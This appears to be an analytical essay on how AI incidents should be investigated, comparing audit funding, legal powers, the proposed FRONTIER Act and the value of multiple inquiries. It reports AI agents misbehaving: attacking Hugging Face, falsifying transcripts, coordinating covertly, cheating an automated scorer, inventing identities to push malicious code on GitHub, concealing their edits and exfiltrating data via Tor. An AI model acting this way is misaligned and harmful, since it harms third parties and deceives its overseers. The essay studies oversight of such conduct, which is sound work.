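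METR's donations already serve part of the purpose of the central pool in Gujarat, because no developer pays METR's salaries. A pool could also buy computing at the normal price, so evaluators would no longer need free credits. Developers might contribute to the pool in proportion to their size, provided they had no say in how evaluators spent the money. However large the pool, evaluators would still depend on developers for access to their models.

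The amount of funding matters as well as its source. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. Evidence from pollution audits in Gujarat supports this, because auditors who charged less than the cost of measuring pollution often didn't measure it properly. An AI evaluator with too little time or computing power may similarly rely on whatever the developer provides.

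Repeat checks would transfer to AI more easily than the rest of the package. A second team could try to reproduce a random fifth of an inquiry's main findings from the original transcripts, without the first team knowing in advance which findings would be checked. This would work well for factual findings, such as which agent sent a message, and less well for judgements about motive or risk, where two competent teams may disagree. It would also miss anything the developer had withheld from both teams.

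Random assignment is the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all doing fairly standard work, and more volunteered than the experiment needed. Only a few organisations can investigate a frontier AI system, and they have different skills. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory that failed to submit an audit, whereas an AI developer can refuse an investigator it doesn't like. Random assignment would therefore achieve little unless a public body could make the developer accept the assigned investigator.

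## The Cyber Safety Review Board and legal powers for AI investigators

The US government has already tried having a public body investigate failures of computer systems. In May 2021, after hackers breached federal agencies through SolarWinds software, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create a Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modelled on the NTSB. The board could not compel anyone to give it evidence, and it lasted less than three years.

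### What the board achieved by asking

The department appointed 15 members in February 2022. About half were government officials, and most of the others worked for security or technology companies. These industry members understood the attacks, but some worked for competitors of the companies under review. The board relied on recusal to handle these conflicts. When it investigated Microsoft, its deputy chair, the Google security executive Heather Adkins, stepped aside. Dmitri Alperovitch, who had co-founded CrowdStrike and left it in 2020, took over the role. This removed a current conflict of interest, but his past role could still look like one because CrowdStrike also competes with Microsoft.

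The Microsoft inquiry is the best evidence that voluntary cooperation can work. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to break into email accounts at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. In a report published in April 2024, the board blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called for an overhaul of its security culture. The board had sources besides Microsoft. The State Department had noticed the intrusion first, and rival cloud providers described how they protected their keys, which showed that Microsoft lacked controls that others had.

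The board also got Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023, the company announced that the hackers probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's state when it fails. By November it had admitted to the board that this account was inaccurate, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Two months after the board's report was published, Microsoft's president told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

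Microsoft had reason to cooperate, since the federal government is a major customer and several of the agencies that buy its software had officials on the board. An AI developer with less government business might have less reason to. The board never learned how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft said it didn't know either, and without subpoena power the board had limited means of checking.

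The board's choice of cases was less impressive. Biden's order told it to start with the SolarWinds attack, but it began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never reviewed SolarWinds. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to write the board into law and give it a limited subpoena power, but Congress did neither.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, citing the misuse of resources. This ended the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies. Nobody had reconstituted the board by July 2026. An executive order had created the board and a memo was enough to dismiss its members, so better cooperation from companies would not have saved it. The NTSB exists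 by statute, so a president would need Congress to abolish it.

### Who can demand evidence after an AI failure

No American body investigates AI failures the way the NTSB investigates transport accidents. State legislatures have mostly required developers to report incidents, not authorised anyone to investigate them. Officials who can only receive reports learn what the developer knows and chooses to write down. They need investigative powers to ask follow-up questions and check the answers against logs and witnesses.

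| Authority | Legal position in December 2026 | What it can get after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 in force since January 2026 | A report from the developer, usually within 15 days |
| New York | RAISE Act signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A report from the developer within 72 hours |
| European Commission's AI Office | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Documents, answers and access to the model |
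| US Federal Trade Commission | Long-standing consumer protection powers, now in use against AI developers | Documents and testimony relevant to unfair or deceptive practices |

California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only California's law, SB 53, has a record so far. The most serious incident of the year, the Hugging Face attack, did not trigger its mandatory reporting, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The OpenAI agents involved in the attack injured nobody and were being evaluated at the time. California is still working out how to apply the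 law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

The EU's AI Act goes further, allowing the Commission to require a developer to supply documents and information about a general-purpose model. If these are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model through its programming interface or source code. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

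A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an inquiry by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. But the panel cannot demand anything from a developer, so it has to persuade the Commission to request any information it needs.

The Act also largely excludes research and testing on a model before its release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so even if the Commission's enforcement powers had started a month earlier, it would have had clear authority over only the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

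In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used legal powers of compulsion the most. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as part of a consumer protection inquiry that began in the summer. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

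The FTC can therefore obtain evidence that no invited evaluator could insist on. In principle it might even demand the unredacted METR report that Anthropic would not show to Parliament, if it could explain why the report was relevant to consumers. But the FTC investigates whether a company treated the public unfairly or deceptively, so it has little reason to work out why hundreds of agents thought an automated scorer would catch them cheating. It also usually keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, and executives who might face penalties will choose their words with a lawyer. Aviation separates safety investigations from blame to avoid such guarded testimony.

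### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9925, which six members of Congress from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. One of the six, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models and have a committee take up the bill in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no action beyond referral to two House committees, and the bill remained a proposal in late November.

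The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Its definition of a critical safety incident is wider than California's and includes loss of control of a model, even if nobody gets hurt, and the theft of a model's weights.

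The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, three days after it found the stolen credentials. A strict official might have decided that the duty to report began much earlier, since in late May OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, and in early July they discovered that agents had taken control of a server. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that neither event qualified. Congress could settle this with one sentence, and the earlier date would be more useful, because a report in May or June might have prevented the attack.

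The report could be very short, because the bill requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and leaves anything else to later regulations. The Under Secretary must review each report, but the reporting rules include no power to interview staff or collect transcripts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats what happens after a report as a separate design choice from questions such as who reports, to whom, and whether near misses count. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules cover those questions in detail but include little about what happens after a report.

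The bill assigns most investigative work to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the Under Secretary would license. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years, would each have to retain one. The IVO would assess the developer's safety practices at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could require an extra assessment after a critical safety incident.

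An IVO would have much better access than METR had at OpenAI. The developer would have to give it access on request to any unredacted records, staff and systems the assessment reasonably required, and the IVO would have to disclose any important limits on access in its report. The IVO would send the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften a draft before the government saw it, as was possible during the four rounds of comments on METR's report about Hugging Face.

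The developer would still publish the report, in redacted form, within 30 days. It could remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material, among other things, but only as far as reasonably necessary, and it would have to describe and justify what it removed. The Under Secretary would have to review a redaction within 30 days if the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, thought it too broad. Anthropic's single explanation for all its redactions to METR's November report would probably not satisfy these rules.

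The weak point is that the developer chooses its IVO from the licensed organisations and presumably pays it, so an IVO that wants to keep its client has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor under Gujarat's old system. But under the bill, an IVO loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. That should make IVOs reluctant to overlook a known fault, though it also gives them a reason to argue after an accident that their earlier advice was adequate.

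The IVO that regularly assesses a developer is a poor choice to investigate that developer's accidents because it may have approved the safeguards that failed. The bill lets the Under Secretary require "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report, without specifying that it must be the developer's own. If this wording allows the government to send in a different IVO, it would be among the bill's most valuable provisions and worth making explicit.

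An earlier draft of the legislation also protected employees who report dangers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the sponsors left those protections out of the bill they introduced. Losing them would probably hurt outside investigators more than a slightly longer reporting deadline would, because investigators often don't know which records to request.

### A government investigator

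In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research proposes that the government investigate incidents. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk of, for example, a major cyberattack. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. If the developer had claimed that a model could not help an amateur find software vulnerabilities, and an amateur then used it to find one, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours.

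Unlike a list of harms, this definition covers near misses and adapts to each system. But it gives developers a reason to write vague claims that no event could weaken, so someone would have to check the wording in advance.

The agency could then investigate with extensive black-box access, some white-box access, and the relevant documents and test results. Ortega wants white-box access mainly to speed up black-box work, since current tools cannot reliably extract the reasons for a model's output. The agency could also require every relevant developer to adopt the fixes it identified. In US aviation, the FAA makes the rules, so the NTSB can criticise rules it did not write. An agency with both powers could act faster, but after a second accident it would have to investigate whether its own fix had failed.

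| Arrangement | Who picks the investigator | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Department of Homeland Security | The public | None | The government |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | The developer, from licensed organisations | Presumably the developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | The developer, with government review of disputed redactions |
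| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | The developer | The developer, but payment cannot depend on the result | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | The developer, which must justify redactions |
| Ortega's incident regime | The agency investigates | Presumably the public | Black-box access, some white-box access and documents | No rule in the core proposal |

Ortega's scheme covers systems that the public can use, although he notes that developers could also write national security cases for internal systems. As it stands, the scheme would probably not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running inside OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use.

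In June 2026 OpenAI also proposed that Congress turn the state laws of California, New York and Illinois into national rules and then bar the states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI also wanted to strengthen CAISI, the federal testing body. The FRONTIER Act would override parts of the same three state laws. One national reporting deadline would be simpler for developers, but if the federal office was too cautious or lost its staff, no state could easily step in.

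### How much access is enough

Proposals tend to treat deeper access as better. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, which they call probes, to perform three auditing tasks. They varied each probe's size, how much of the audited model it could access, and how many of the model's responses it had.

The first task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.03 at most, because the answer depends on the model's outputs, which the probe already had. More responses and a larger probe reduced it by up to about 0.10.

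In the second task, the probe had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a question or swapped in its response to a different one. A probe given only the model's final yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however much data it had. It did better when it was also given the model's raw score, and better still with some of the internal layers. It is harder for a developer to fake all the internal activity that should have produced an answer than to swap the answer itself.

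The third task was to recognise lies told by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internals averaged 0.90, those with 100 transcripts and one internal layer averaged 0.92, and those with 3,000 transcripts and one layer averaged 0.98. Further layers added very little. When the researchers tested fully equipped probes on kinds of lie that were not in their training, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lie extra access made the results worse.

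Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could sometimes trade one resource for another, for example by providing more data where a company refuses deeper access to its model. That is reasonable for routine audits, but the first two tasks used tiny models built for the experiment. The charts also report only the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, which makes the probes look better than they would in a typical run.

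The results are harder to apply to an incident. The researchers did not vary access to deployment logs, internal documents or staff, which were what METR most needed at OpenAI. New queries to a model cannot recover a missing transcript of what it did in July. The second task is the most relevant, because an investigator also has to check whether the record is genuine. The results of that task support demanding something that the party under investigation would find hard to fake.

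### Secrets, politics and scarce expertise

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary access to a model to infer how it works, extract some of its training data or copy its abilities. An incident file may also contain working instructions for an attack, which a government would not want published for national security reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, outsiders could see the material under security rules, officials could get the full report on request, and a redacted version would be published. This is better than letting the developer decide. However, the government's copies would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public would depend on officials to challenge excessive secrecy.

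The security rules could obstruct an investigator. For yearly compliance audits, the bill lets a developer restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises. An auditor could still compare a policy with a checklist under those restrictions, but an investigator could not reconstruct five days of activity from 1,300 transcripts. The rules for IVOs are better because they require any restriction to be narrowly tailored, and an incident investigator should have at least that protection.

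Recent events also justify concern about political control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop* that the government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. The FRONTIER Act would have the same department license the IVOs, order extra assessments and rule on redactions, under an official appointed by the commerce secretary.

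The bill would limit this power somewhat by requiring any emergency order to suspend a model to include a written finding and its factual basis. It would also let state attorneys general receive the assessment reports and sue over violations. Congress could instead create a separate board whose members serve fixed terms, as the NTSB's do. But fixed terms have offered less protection since mid-2026, when the Supreme Court ended limits on the president's power to remove agency officials. Sending the evidence to several recipients who answer to different voters may be a more dependable safeguard.

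The shortage of experts is the most practical difficulty. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, expects the bill to create a competitive market of verifiers. It might, since guaranteed demand from the richest AI companies would attract new firms, but letting developers choose their own verifiers can also reward the least demanding firm. The drafters seem to have expected a slow start. Developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with the capacity to do the work, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence from the industry.

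Public bodies could also employ the experts directly, as the UK has done at AISI. But one of AISI's own tests went wrong in July 2026.

### When the government ran the test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of seven models on simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 test runs.

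| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the models is less informative than it looks, because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left.

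On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone being alert.

AISI is fairly critical of itself in the report. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit this quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. AISI adds that this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. These admissions make the report more credible, and GitHub has confirmed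 that some of the actions broke its rules.

Even so, AISI designed the test, held the transcripts, led the investigation and wrote the conclusions. This put it in the same position as OpenAI and Anthropic after their own incidents. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left on the site. That was responsible toward other users, but outsiders can no longer examine the originals and have to trust that AISI kept complete copies. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found that none fully explains what people must preserve when they stop a system.

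AISI intends to have METR carry out an independent review, but had not yet settled the review's scope when it published the report. METR does not appear to have published a review since. It has the right skills, but it would be examining one of its own funders. Anthropic and OpenAI are also helping AISI to investigate, and each has a reason to prefer that the cause be the test's design rather than its own model.

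The evidence in this case is at least split among several parties. AISI has the transcripts, the two developers have the models and their training records, and GitHub should have logs that no agent could alter. A reviewer with no financial tie to any of them could compare all three sets of evidence. A parliamentary committee could appoint such a reviewer, and the committee would be in a stronger position with AISI than with Anthropic, because AISI is part of a government that answers to Parliament.

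## Whether several investigations found more than one

Most of the failures described above had more than one investigation. So did the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where the company and government scientists offered rival explanations.

| Case | Inquiries | Evidence | Found only by a later or rival inquiry | Error corrected | Left open | First and last report |
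|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | 3 | Hugging Face used its own logs; OpenAI and METR shared OpenAI's records | Falsified transcripts; hundreds of agents working together | The impression of a single intruder | The agents' motive | 3 days; 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's agent incidents, 2026 | 1 published; METR's pending | Anthropic's records | Nothing yet | None yet | Whether Anthropic's search was complete | No METR findings by 5 December |
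| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 5 | Shared Boeing and FAA data; separate maintenance and company records | Boeing's 2012 simulator result | None that Ethiopia accepted | Why the second aircraft's sensor failed; the crew's part | 11 months after the first crash; almost 4 years after the second |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | At least 6 | One shared blowout preventer; separate records and interviews | Pressure inside the drill pipe; miswired control pods | DNV's reason for ruling out internal pressure | How the cement failed | 5 months; 6 years |
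| Fukushima, 2011 | 4, then the new regulator's analysis | Mostly TEPCO's records; separate interviews | The old regulator's reliance on power companies | Tsunami arrival times; a suspected large leak in Unit 1 | Why operators switched off the condensers | 11 months; over 3 years |
| Gander, 1985 | 1, split five to four, then a judge's review | Shared, and mostly thrown away | Signs that one engine was already slow | None; the judge accepted neither explanation | The cause | 3 years for the report and dissent |
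| Challenger, 1986 | 2, one with Feynman's appendix | A shared database; Feynman's own interviews | The gap between engineers' and managers' estimates of risk | The idea that NASA kept astronauts out of management | Whether communication or judgement mattered more | 4 months; 9 months |
| Bhopal, 1984 | At least 2 rival technical inquiries | One site, with disputed access to its workers | Faults in the plant's design; a theory of sabotage | None that both sides accepted | How water got into the tank | Under 4 months; 3½ years |

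Every later or rival inquiry that has reported added to what the others found, usually because it had evidence they lacked, such as Boeing's internal records or the Japanese regulator's correspondence with power companies. The main exception is the Deepwater Horizon's buckled pipe, which the CSB explained largely by reasoning better about pressure readings that DNV already had.

Later investigations corrected earlier findings less often than they added to them, and corrections depended on evidence surviving. Japan's new regulator could still open the flooded switchgear three years after the Fukushima accident, but little physical evidence from the Gander crash was left to examine.

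### What counts as a better finding

Better findings could mean that investigators identify more of the real causes, that they blame fewer things that played no part, or that companies operate more safely afterwards. An extra inquiry can improve one of these without the others. At Gander, the dissenters added a fire to the list of possible causes, but a judge found even less evidence for it than for ice. The CSB gave the best account of the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, but its volume on regulation came out a year after the offshore regulator proposed new rules.

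The cases can't prove that having more inquiries caused the better findings. Governments order extra inquiries into the worst and most contested accidents, which probably have more causes to find. Later investigators also have more time and can read the earlier reports, so one inquiry with six years and all the test data might have done as well as six separate ones. Well-known cases are also a biased sample, because a second inquiry that confirms the first attracts little attention. A fair test would be to assign incidents at random to one investigation or two, give each incident the same total budget, and compare the findings.

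### The arithmetic of a second investigator

Suppose that each of two investigators has a probability p of finding a particular cause. If their results are unrelated, both miss it with probability (1 − p)². In practice investigators tend to read the same files and interview the same people, so they often fail together. The correlation r measures this tendency. It is 0 if one investigator's success tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The probability that both miss the cause is then:

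(1 − p)² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.6, a single investigator misses the cause 40% of the time. Two investigators both miss it 16% of the time if r = 0, and 28% of the time if r = 0.5. Adding the second investigator reduces the chance of missing the cause by p(1 − p)(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit. The benefit is largest when p is about a half, and small if the cause is obvious or if hardly anyone could find it.

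Investigators can also name false causes. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly blaming a particular innocent factor, and their mistakes are unrelated. A reader who accepts everything that either investigator names will learn of the real cause 84% of the time, but will believe the false one 19% of the time. Accepting only what both name reduces these figures to 36% and 1%. If their mistakes are instead correlated, with r = 0.5, both will blame the innocent factor 5.5% of the time. Agreement is therefore much less reassuring when inquiries share evidence.

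A shared file also limits how much adding teams can reduce the chance that a cause is missed. If a developer's selection of records includes evidence of a cause 80% of the time, and an investigator who has the evidence spots it 75% of the time, then p is again 0.6. Two teams working separately from the same selection both miss the cause 25% of the time, and three teams all miss it 21% of the time. Adding more teams can't bring this below 20%, because the selection lacks the evidence that often. If three teams had unrelated sets of evidence, they would all miss the cause about 6% of the time.

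In this example, expanding the file is better than adding a third team. If the file included the evidence 95% of the time, two teams would both miss the cause only 11% of the time. METR probably gained more when OpenAI enlarged its set of transcripts from about 285 to 1,300 than it would have from a second team reading the original 285.

### Estimating the causes nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many causes two inquiries have both missed. If one inquiry finds n₁ causes, the other finds n₂, and m causes appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

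N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one inquiry finds 8 causes, a second finds 10, and 5 causes appear in both. The second inquiry found 5 of the first one's 8, which suggests that it finds about 62.5% of all causes. If its 10 causes are 62.5% of the total, the total is 16. Together the two inquiries found 13 different causes, so about 3 have not been found.

The estimate is valid only if one inquiry finding a cause doesn't make the other more likely to find it. If both inquiries rely on the same data selected by the developer, this condition fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 20 causes, but the developer's file contains evidence of only 16. Two teams that find 8 and 10 of those 16 would, on average, have 5 in common. The formula again gives 16, which is the number of causes with evidence in the file, so the teams conclude that they missed 3 causes when they missed 7.

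The error gets worse if both teams notice the same easy causes. With 7 causes in common, the formula gives a total of about 11, the number the teams have already found. The more alike the two inquiries are, the more complete their findings appear. Rivals who look in different places make the estimate too high. If BP had listed mostly Transocean's failings and Transocean mostly BP's, the small overlap would have suggested a large number of undiscovered causes.

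The estimate is also unreliable when the counts are small. In the original example, if an analyst decided that one of the 5 shared causes was two different causes, one found by each investigation, the estimate of unseen causes would rise from 3 to 6. Causes are harder to count than fish, because "the sensor failed" and "the software relied on one sensor" might be one cause or two. The method is more useful as a warning that some causes are probably missing than as a count of them.

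This approach works better on records. METR used similar logic when it checked sampled messages against agents' transcripts. The check was informative because the agents had written the messages long before anyone at OpenAI chose which transcripts to share. But the message board was not a complete record. METR reports OpenAI's estimate that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the package server. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services, which neither the board nor that estimate covers.

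### Many teams with the same data

Experienced researchers can disagree even when they have the same evidence and no stake in the answer. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams tested whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2.93 means that the odds of a red card were almost three times as high for dark-skinned players. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. Neither the analysts' expertise and prior beliefs nor other analysts' ratings of their work readily explained the differences.

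In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12. Two conclusions picked at random would differ about 55% of the time.

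Breznau and colleagues expected to explain the disagreement, so they recorded every step of each team's work. They identified 107 choices that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include, and also measured the researchers' expertise and attitudes. These factors together left 95.2% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. Teams also interpreted similar numbers differently. The share of a team's own tests that supported its conclusion accounted for only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

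Every team could revise its analysis after seeing the others' results, but none did. Some results did change when the organisers re-ran the teams' code and found mistakes. This suggests that a second inquiry is more likely to correct the first by reproducing its work than by just publishing a different answer.

The disagreement may be exaggerated. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because they could choose among measures of immigration and six areas of policy, from pensions to housing. Immigration could easily affect support for some of these policies and not others. Similarly, two accident reports may seem to disagree about "the cause" when one explains what started the failure and the other why nothing stopped it.

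Researchers disagree about whether the analysts' politics affected their answers. The 2022 study found no such effect, but Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the same experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and reported one. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it had a more positive effect on support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. Auspurg and Brüderl reply in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that a coding error had excluded four teams whose results contradicted the theory. Including them made the effect statistically insignificant. Borjas and Breznau deny in *A lack of robustness in robustness checking* that there was an error. Whoever is right about the coding, the finding is weak evidence of bias because it depends on how researchers treat four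 of 71 teams.

These studies probably overstate how much AI investigators would disagree about plain facts. Two competent teams should agree on which agent uploaded a file. They are more likely to differ on why hundreds of agents joined an attack, or how much a training reward contributed, because those questions leave more room for the kinds of choices Breznau and colleagues recorded.

Accident investigators make such choices partly by adopting a method. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared eight investigation manuals in 2009 and summed up the danger as "what you look for is what you find". Every manual contains assumptions about how accidents happen, and the causes investigators report reflect those assumptions. Methods also change. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' Loss Prevention Bulletin (2014) notes that investigators once commonly blamed individual workers, but do so less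 now that they know more about human factors and layers of protection. Two inquiries that use the same method can therefore miss the same causes even if they collect their evidence separately.

### AI analysts with the same habits

METR used agents running on one model for most of its reading, so it matters whether AI analysts make the same mistakes. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that separate runs often disagreed on whether the same data supported a hypothesis. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about one set of stock-market data and disagreed about as much as human teams had. Much of the disagreement was between different models, because each model consistently used some measures more than others.

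Agents can also share habits that few people have. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents did Breznau's task, and every statistical model they built adjusted for national income per person, compared with only 8% of the human teams' models. Two inquiries that use the same AI model to read transcripts are therefore likely to have a higher r than two that use unrelated models, even if the investigators never speak to each other.

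Such problems are hard to detect from the finished report. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI agents different personas was enough to make them report opposing conclusions from the same data. Yet 86% of the reports passed a methodological review by other AI systems, and 78% satisfied a majority of independent human experts. A reviewer of an AI inquiry therefore needs a record of how the analysis agents searched and what they discarded, as well as their conclusions.

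### Rival parties as investigators

Investigators with opposed interests have a reason to look in different places, which should lower r. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when a decision maker can learn the truth from people who have a stake in the outcome and can withhold evidence but not fake it. If the decision maker knows what each party wants and what evidence it could have shown, competition between the parties may be unnecessary, because the decision maker can infer that any withheld evidence is unfavorable to the party withholding it. Competition alone generally isn't enough for a poorly informed decision maker, but it can make up for the lack of knowledge if the parties' interests are opposed enough.

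According to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), the full truth is revealed if, whatever it is, at least one party wants it known. This condition held for BP's and Transocean's mistakes, because each company wanted the other's known, but not for causes that neither would gain from revealing.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole add an argument about effort. In their 1999 model, which Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise, gathering information takes effort that nobody else can observe, and the employer can base pay only on the final decision. Two advocates with opposed interests do better than one neutral investigator, because they either find more or cost less. An advocate has a clear reason to keep searching, whereas a neutral investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides may leave the decision unchanged and so look no more useful than one who found nothing.

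Competition can also reduce what the public learns. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug companies, each of which can reveal how well its own drug works. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half of patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. The companies' shares of patients are:

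| | Company B stays silent | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company A stays silent | 25% each | A 40%, B 20% |
| Company A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | 34% each |

The companies would do better if both revealed the facts, but each gains by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that if each party alone could reveal as much as all the parties together, competition never leaves people less informed than collusion would.

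The parties to an AI incident are usually far from meeting that condition. Hugging Face, for example, could not have published OpenAI's transcripts or training records. An outside investigator with access to both companies' evidence would come much closer. The model also leaves out some practical obstacles, since it assumes that producing information takes no money or effort and that nobody can hide the important parts among useless material.

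### Sagan's warning about redundancy

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. A common-mode error defeats every safeguard at once. Shirking means that people do less because they expect someone else to do the job, and overcompensation means that they take bigger risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. The simulation shows that the reasoning is consistent but doesn't show that real guards behave this way.

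Inquiries are open to the same problems. After Fukushima, TEPCO and the government committee both used the same wrong tsunami times, which was a common-mode error. Shirking is harder to identify from outside, but Japan's parliament came close to it when it left unresolved questions from its own inquiry to TEPCO and the new regulator. None of the eight accidents involved a clear case of overcompensation, but it could happen in AI if a developer released a model earlier because it expected several outside groups to catch any problem.

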